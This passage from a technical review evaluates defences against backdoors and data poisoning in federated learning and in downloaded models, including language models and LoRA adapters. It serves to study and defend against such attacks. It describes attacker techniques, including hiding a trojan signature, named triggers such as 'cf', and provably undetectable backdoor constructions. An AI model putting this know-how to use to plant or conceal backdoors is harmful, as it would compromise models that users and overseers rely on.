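The gaps under the untargeted attacks, about 29 and 34 points on MNIST, are far too large to dismiss in this way. They are the best figures in favour of FreqFed over FLAME, but FLAME's majority rule could produce them even if the transform adds nothing. Suppose 100 clients take part and 51 are honest. FLAME needs a cluster of at least 51 members, so if even one honest client falls outside it, the cluster must include a malicious one. FreqFed accepts the largest cluster, whatever its size. If clients with scrambled labels end up scattered, as seems likely, FreqFed can leave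 out many honest clients and still pick a cluster that contains only honest ones.

FLAME does much better against an untargeted attack when there are fewer attackers. Nguyen and colleagues tested such an attack on CIFAR-10, where their standard set-up has 20% malicious clients. The attack lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 46.7%, and FLAME restored it to 91.3%. This was a different attack, so the result does not prove that the majority rule causes the gaps, but it makes that explanation more plausible.

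The baselines also perform inconsistently across these papers. In the FreqFed paper, FoolsGold, which gives less influence to clients that resemble each other too closely, keeps the attack success rate at 0% on CIFAR-10 and network traffic. In the FLAME paper, the same type of attack has a 100% success rate against it on both. Taking the median of each weight fails on network traffic in the FreqFed paper but succeeds in the FLAME paper. The two papers come from overlapping teams and use the same datasets. If small differences in set-up can turn complete success into complete failure, a gap between two defences in one table is weak evidence about why one did better.

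There is one hint that the transform, or something else in FreqFed's filter, may help. Nguyen and colleagues mention an attack on graph networks by Jing Xu and colleagues, who reported that it got past FLAME but had implemented only FLAME's clustering step, without the clipping or noise. The same attack failed against FreqFed in all 15 combinations of dataset and graph network tested. So clustering low-frequency coefficients apparently stopped an attack that clustering raw weights did not. But the two teams may have used different clustering settings and attack strengths, and an experiment that varied only the transform would be much more convincing.

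Other researchers have had mixed results with FLAME. *Defending the Edge* (2025) tests it on CIFAR-10 with similar data for every client. Six backdoor attacks had success rates between 12% and 18% against FLAME, compared with 90% to 95% without a defence. Dao and colleagues tested it on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Against a fixed trigger pattern, it caught 69.4% of the malicious models, but only 13.5% of the models it flagged were malicious. It wrongly rejected 39.3% of honest models overall. DeepSight, which inspects models in other ways, caught 93.7% of the malicious models, and 58.1% of those it flagged were malicious. FLAME's filter could clearly be improved on, but the DCT is only one possible way to do that.

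### Middle frequencies and the largest coefficients

TASER, Huang and Yang's defence for drone swarms, uses the transform to select which parts of an update to keep. It doesn't compare clients, so the argument about preserved distances doesn't apply. Keeping the largest 10% of the coefficients gives a different update from keeping the largest 10% of the weight changes.

The motivation is the middle-frequency trace of stealthy attacks described earlier. Huang and Yang found it in a heatmap with one cell for each frequency and round. Each cell holds the share of malicious clients with high energy at that frequency minus the same share for clean clients. If the trace appears generally, FreqFed's triangle could miss part of the evidence. But the two methods arrange the weights differently, so the middle of Huang and Yang's long list doesn't correspond to any particular region of FreqFed's square.

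A drone running TASER first transforms the gradient from each of its own training batches. It then gives every frequency $k$ a score:

$$\text{score}[k] = \alpha \sum_b \hat g_b[k]^2 + (1-\alpha)\left|\sum_b \hat g_b[k]\right|$$

Here $\hat g_b[k]$ is the coefficient from batch $b$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term increases with energy and the second with agreement between batches. If two batches have coefficients of 2 and 2, the terms are 8 and 4, but if the coefficients are 2 and −2, the terms are 8 and 0. The balance drifts during training because the first term contains squares. When all gradients shrink to a tenth, the first term shrinks to a hundredth and the second only to a tenth.

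The drone keeps the frequencies with the highest scores, requests its neighbours' coefficients at those frequencies, and combines the coefficients they return. The inverse transform turns the result into an update. The update excludes frequencies that the drone did not request, so a backdoor that relies on them should weaken.

Huang and Yang simulated 200 clients. Forty were malicious, and 30% of their data was poisoned. Ten randomly chosen clients took part in each of 100 rounds. The main test trained the image network VGG-9 on CIFAR-10 under PFedBA, a stealthy attack that tunes the trigger so that its gradient aligns with that of the main task.

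Keeping 10% of the frequencies lowered the attack success rate to about 15% and left accuracy within 5% of the baseline. Keeping 30% let part of the backdoor survive, while keeping only 5% badly damaged the model's performance. TASER kept the attack success rate below 20% across CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, and against an attack that uses unusual images.

That is a useful reduction, but the backdoor still works on roughly one triggered image in seven. It also isn't clear that the reduction comes from selecting by frequency. Throwing away any 90% of an update could weaken a fragile backdoor. Huang and Yang did not try keeping a random tenth of the frequencies, or applying the same score to the raw gradient. The drones also broadcast the list of frequencies they request, so a malicious neighbour could put its backdoor in those frequencies. Neither of the tested attacks does this.

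Anusuya and Renuka (2026), in *An Approach Utilizing Frequency Analysis to Counteract Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, keep only the five largest coefficients of each model, whatever their frequency. With so few numbers, the selection matters a lot. Randomly projecting two unrelated updates to five numbers would typically shift the cosine between them by more than 0.4, compared with 0.002 for FreqFed's triangle.

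The method sorts coefficients by absolute value, so comparing two clients' lists entry by entry may mean comparing coefficients of different cosine waves. The comparison still picks up unusually large changes, since enlarging all of a model's coefficients also enlarges the top five. The printed algorithm makes the method less clear, because it computes a spectrum for each weight across the clients. The clients have no natural order, so that spectrum would depend on how the server numbers them.

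Eleven clients trained on MNIST, and two or three of them sent models damaged by noisy images or manipulated gradients. Anusuya and Renuka passed the five numbers to three standard detection methods. Two of these methods found all the attacked clients, while k-means missed some when there were three. Their method as a whole had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.91.

These attacks were obvious. The damaged models had accuracies between 60% and 64%, compared with 97% to 98% for the others, and none contained a backdoor. Anusuya and Renuka compare their method with raw gradients, but only on how much computation each requires. Measuring the length of each update might have identified the same clients with even less computation.

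### Tests of FreqFed by other researchers

In Huang and Yang's tests of defences, FreqFed did much better than Multi-Metrics, which combines several distance measures. But FreqFed sometimes selected a cluster with many attackers, and the attack success rate jumped in the next round.

Such failures are expected in their set-up. With 40 malicious clients among 200 and ten clients chosen per round, at least half of those chosen are malicious in about 2.9% of rounds. The chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is about 95%. Any defence that accepts the largest group can fail in such a round, whether it compares coefficients or raw weights. Huang and Yang do not report how many attackers took part in the rounds where FreqFed failed, so it could also have failed when attackers were a minority.

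In a test on language models, FreqFed did no better than a method that uses raw updates. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026), ten clients fine-tuned models with 7 billion weights to answer questions. The clients trained only LoRA matrices and, as in the ProtegoFed tests, some unknowingly held poisoned examples.

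Zhao and colleagues compared FreqFed with Krum, which computes ordinary distances between updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours. When fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, both methods held the attack success rate near zero and lost 1% to 2% of accuracy on average. Both failed when more than half of the clients had poisoned data.

This suggests that FreqFed still works with much larger models than those in its original tests. It is also the most direct evidence that a defence can do the same job using raw updates. However, the conditions were easy, because all clients had similar data and nobody tried to disguise an update. With one affected client in ten, the backdoor succeeded less than 1% of the time even without a defence, though with four in ten it succeeded more than 60% of the time. Krum failed on all three datasets under a deliberate attack in the FreqFed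 paper. Krum also keeps a single model, while FreqFed keeps a whole cluster, so the two differ in more than the transform.

*TrojanDam* (2025), which presents another defence, tests FLAME and FreqFed against the same attacks. This comparison can help a server operator choose between them, but it can't isolate the effect of the transform, because FLAME also clips updates and adds noise.

### The missing controls

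To isolate the transform, an experimenter would run FreqFed again with one change at a time and leave the attack, the data and the clustering settings alone. Three changes would settle most of the question:

| Change | What it would mean if FreqFed rejected the same clients |
|---|---|
| Cluster the raw weights | The transform and the triangle are unnecessary for detection |
| Keep equally many coefficients, chosen at random | Low frequencies have no special value |
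| Renumber the hidden neurons in the same way for every client | The defence doesn't depend on which neurons happen to be neighbours |

If the rejected clients changed after renumbering, the server's verdict would depend on an arbitrary numbering.

The papers on FreqFed and TASER, and the one by Anusuya and Renuka, include none of these controls. This is surprising, because the controls need no new kind of attack or data. The server already holds the raw weights and can cluster them by skipping the transform.

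A test that needs even less computation would use saved models from a single round in which the experimenter knows which clients are malicious. For each pair of clients, the experimenter would divide the squared distance between their low-frequency lists by the squared distance between their weights. If the differences are unstructured, this ratio should be 12.5% for every pair in the light ResNet-18, with a standard deviation of only about 0.03 percentage points. A clearly higher ratio for pairs of one honest and one malicious client than for pairs of honest clients would be evidence that backdoors show up at low frequencies.

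## Checking a single model against a trusted copy

A user with a downloaded model and a trusted copy can check whether the two differ, whether they differ more than legitimate fine-tuning or compression would explain, and whether the difference is a backdoor. Low-frequency components can help show that a change is unusual, but they can't show that it is a backdoor without labelled examples of backdoored models.

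### Has the file changed?

Comparing cryptographic hashes shows whether a model file is identical to the trusted copy. SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. Changing one bit of one weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Comparing the low-frequency cosine components is a poor substitute for comparing all the weights. It can miss a change, because an attacker can alter only the seven eighths of the coefficients outside the low-frequency triangle.

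A hash can't show how large a change is. Rounding a model from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, alters nearly every weight, but the length of the change vector is only about 0.15% of the length of the weight vector. If the supplier claims that the download is just a rounded version, the user can round the trusted copy with the same software and compare hashes again, or use that rounded copy instead of the download. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat because the user rarely has the training data or knows the order of the batches.

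### Is the change unusual?

Let $R$ be the trusted weights, $W$ the suspect weights and $U = W - R$ the change. If the supplier trained $W$ starting from $R$, the neurons keep their numbering, so the subtraction compares corresponding weights. The user can then measure the length of $U$ or the energy of its low-frequency components, but needs backdoor-free fine-tuned versions of the same model to know what values are normal.

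Suppose the user has $n$ such versions and flags any model whose measurement is higher than all of theirs. If the next honest model comes from the same population, each of the $n+1$ models is equally likely to have the highest value, so the chance of a false alarm is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

A false-alarm rate of 5% therefore requires 19 honest models, and a rate of 0.1% requires 999. The assumption about the population is the weak point, because a developer who trains for longer, uses a higher learning rate or teaches the model a new language will probably produce an unusually large change for legitimate reasons.

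A backdoor can also be too small to stand out. Suppose an attacker mixes a few poisoned examples into ordinary fine-tuning, and the backdoor's part of $U$ is a tenth as long as the clean part and perpendicular to it. The total length grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 0.5%, and clean fine-tuning runs could easily differ by more than that. Measuring just the low frequencies would help only if the backdoor were concentrated there.

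### Is the change a backdoor?

Even a change far outside the normal range may be harmless. A company might train its support model to reply "Connecting you to an agent" whenever a customer types a certain code word. An attacker could train the model to give the same reply to a secret word, and the two changes might have nearly identical spectra. The difference is whether the model's owner knows about the rule and wants it, which can't be determined from the weights. A detector can at best learn from labelled examples which changes tend to come with backdoors.

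Nobody seems to have published a test of low-frequency cosine comparison in this setting. A brief search for tests on language models and adapters found none. The closest evidence comes from detectors that use the weights in other ways.

### A signature in the last layer

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, found a sign of backdoors that can be checked without a trusted copy. A classifier's last layer has a row of weights for each class, with one weight for each feature from the layer below. Training on an image adds a positive multiple of its features to the row for its labelled class and subtracts positive multiples from the other rows. Triggered images come from every class but all have the attacker's target label, so the target's row gains features from every class. These features are outputs of a ReLU function and are never negative, so adding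 them should raise the row's average weight.

To find such a row, they sort the average weights of the $C$ rows from lowest, $w_1$, to highest, $w_C$, and compute

$$Q = \frac{w_C - w_{C-1}}{w_C - w_1}$$

For averages of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.09, $Q$ is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. A high $Q$ means that one class's average is far above the rest.

Apart from a scale factor, a row's average is its zero-frequency cosine coefficient, and zero is the only frequency along an axis of hidden neurons whose coefficient doesn't change when the neurons are renumbered. This is good evidence that a backdoor can show up in one particular coefficient per class, but it doesn't support using a triangle of low frequencies taken from a whole packed model, which mixes these averages with everything else.

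Fields and colleagues tested the method on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection. When the trigger was a coloured polygon, the method missed 2% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones at a cut-off of 0.38. For triggers that apply a photo filter to the whole image, the paper gives two different miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 9%, with 2% in the text and 16.3% in the table.

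The method also missed a backdoor in a network that estimates people's ages. The attack had raised the average weight of the target class and lowered the others, but the target's average had started unusually low. With a trusted copy, the user could have looked for the class whose average had risen instead of the one with the highest average.

An attacker who knows the method can penalise a high target average during training. On traffic signs, the penalty hid the signature and modestly reduced both accuracy, from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the attack success rate, from 99.1% to 98.3%. However, it also shifted many of the target row's weights to nearly the same small negative value, which is easy to spot.

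The signature doesn't seem to carry over to language models. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) examined models that look for defects in programs, with renamed variables as the trigger. Four of them should have been easy cases because fine-tuning had changed only the last layer. Their attack success rates were above 60%, but the target class's weights showed no major shift. This may be because the last layer of a language model usually receives both positive and negative inputs, so the argument for a higher average no longer holds.

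### Learning from labelled models

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the weights of models known to be clean or backdoored. They selected the 1,000 weights that individually best separated the two groups, then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each selected weight a positive or negative influence on the score.

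The researchers also tested whether a trusted copy improves detection. In most TrojAI rounds, all models with the same architecture, clean or backdoored, were fine-tuned from one public model, so the classifier could use either the full weights or their changes from that model. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

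| TrojAI round | Changes from the public model | Full weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 11, image recognition | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Subtracting the trusted weights helped in three of the four rounds. The clean models had also been fine-tuned, so the classifier must have learned more than whether a model had changed. It could do so because it had labelled examples of both clean and backdoored models.

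The trusted copy must be an ancestor of the suspect model. In a separate competition, where every model had started from its own random weights, the classifier's average AUC over four tasks was 0.67. Sorting the weights within each layer removed the arbitrary neuron order and raised the average to 0.94. For TrojAI's question-answering models, which shared a starting point, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81, probably because it discarded information about each weight's position. A cosine comparison with a separately trained model would have the same problem with neuron order, and sorting wouldn't fix it because it would destroy the arrangement that the frequencies describe.

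The sizes of the weights alone were of little use for detecting backdoors. Huster and colleagues expected backdoored models to have larger weights, since they must react strongly to a small trigger. In one round, classifying models by the average size of their weight arrays worked no better than guessing. A classifier that used the size of each array separately was right 64% of the time.

The method generally needs about 50 labelled models per architecture. It also failed in round 13, where the test models had different triggers and a different distribution from the training models. A user who screens downloads is in a similar position, because attackers don't supply labelled examples in advance. The method did better in a smaller experiment with clothing images, where classifiers trained on one trigger and tested on another had AUCs between 0.83 and 1.0 after sorting.

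*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, similarly concludes that weight analysis in general is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available. One team's classifier, which used simple statistics and singular values of the weights, had an AUC of 0.99 in three rounds, but 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 in the last of three rounds on malware detectors. Detection also became less accurate as models grew, possibly because a large network has spare capacity in which many small changes can add up to a backdoor. The decline could also occur because larger models give the classifier more features but no more examples to learn from.

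Trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the programme's most successful approach, particularly for larger models, but it takes much more computation. Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem for both approaches. They also found that clean models can learn weaknesses, called "natural trojans", from misleading patterns in ordinary data. A trusted copy may contain these weaknesses too, and an attacker can exploit them much like a backdoor.

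### Adapters for language models

Developers often share a fine-tuned language model as a LoRA adapter, a file with only the small added matrices, for use with a public base model. Multiplying the adapter's matrices gives the change $U$, so the user doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per detector. Between 1% and 5% of the backdoored adapters' training data was poisoned, and the triggers were the string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The detectors used 20 numbers per adapter, five for each of four attention matrices in a single layer. They correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new backdoored adapters for each base model.

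Measured one at a time, the size of the change was the least informative feature. These are average AUCs over the four matrices, with the direction of each feature chosen to suit it:

| Feature of the change | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size (Frobenius norm) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Largest singular value's share of the total | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
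| Evenness of the singular values (entropy) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| How extreme the largest entries are (kurtosis) | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

A backdoored adapter therefore differs from a clean one more in how few directions its weight change is concentrated in than in the size of that change. An orthonormal DCT of each matrix would not change the first four features, because it preserves singular values. It would affect only the kurtosis, and nobody has tested whether this would help or hurt detection.

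*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found, by contrast, that simple measures of the change's size perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters in one group for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5. That study combined measurements from 196 matrices across the whole model, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined one layer and a wide variety of honest tasks. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so a rule about size learned from one collection of adapters may well fail on another.

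The perfect score of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also depends on familiar test cases. The new backdoored adapters used the same two trigger types as the training set, the clean ones came from datasets the detector had already seen, and the attackers did not try to evade it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors escape every efficient test, meaning any test that runs in polynomial time. The cosine transform runs in polynomial time, so the proofs apply to it.

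One backdoor construction works on any classifier. The attacker adds a small network that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest, and takes over the output if it is. Without the attacker's secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and the backdoored model differ. This holds if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, as most cryptographers believe. Running the download and the trusted copy on the same inputs therefore won't reveal the backdoor. Comparing the files will, because their hashes differ and the download contains the added network's weights, which the trusted copy doesn't have.

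Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple types of network with one hidden layer. One of them classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_i w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\bigr)$$

Training sets only the output weights $w_i$, while the vectors $g_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ are random and stay fixed. The attacker draws the $g_i$ from a distribution with a hidden regularity. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the classification. Distinguishing these vectors from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. For the other type of network, which uses ReLU, the proof assumes that a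 sparse signal hidden in random data is hard to detect.

"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the results of backdoored training from those of honest training. Whether a trusted copy helps depends on who planted the backdoor:

- If the publisher rigged the random numbers, the copy contains the backdoor too and its hash matches. No clean earlier version exists, because the attack comes before training.
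- If someone later replaced a clean model with a rigged one, the copy exposes the switch. Honest fine-tuning of this type of network would change only the $w_i$, but here the $g_i$ differ as well.
- If the supplier claims to have retrained the model from new random numbers, an honest model would differ from the copy just as much, so the comparison doesn't help.

The proofs don't show whether an attacker who starts from a clean, deep network can always make a backdoor look like harmless fine-tuning. This case matters most to someone with a trusted copy.

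Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the theory to deep networks whose first layer is an untrained random matrix, with some conditions on the other layers and the inputs. Even a detector with unlimited computing power does only slightly better than guessing. Their backdoor works differently, letting its owner change an input greatly while barely changing the output. They also point out that in the cosine-based construction of 2022, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

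A more encouraging result concerns attackers who can only poison training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that a defender can reconstruct the rule for what counts as a trigger if that rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The defender can do this by repeating the attacker's training on as many labelled examples as the attacker used. This could help after an incident has revealed triggered inputs, but it doesn't help to screen a downloaded model, because the proof doesn't cover how to find triggered inputs or detect a backdoor.

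### How many alarms would be real

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models on a download site has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the detector flags 95 of these. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

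$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

The false-alarm rate has by far the largest effect on this figure. The last column below uses the rule from earlier, where the user sets the cut-off at the highest value among $n$ honest models:

| False-alarm rate | Flagged models that have a backdoor | Honest models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 19 |
| 1% | 8.7% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 48.7% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 90.5% | 9,999 |

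Published tests are far too small to demonstrate the lower rates. A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, like those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence. AUC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common backdoors are. If half the models in a test set had backdoors, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

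The detector is still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. Among the models it doesn't flag, only about 1 in 19,000 has a backdoor. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the share of models with backdoors would rise to about 27% among those flagged by both. Trigger inversion is a natural choice for the second test, since it examines the model's behaviour instead of its weights and is too slow to run on every download. A simpler option for a user with a trusted copy is to discard the flagged model and repeat the fine-tuning on the copy.
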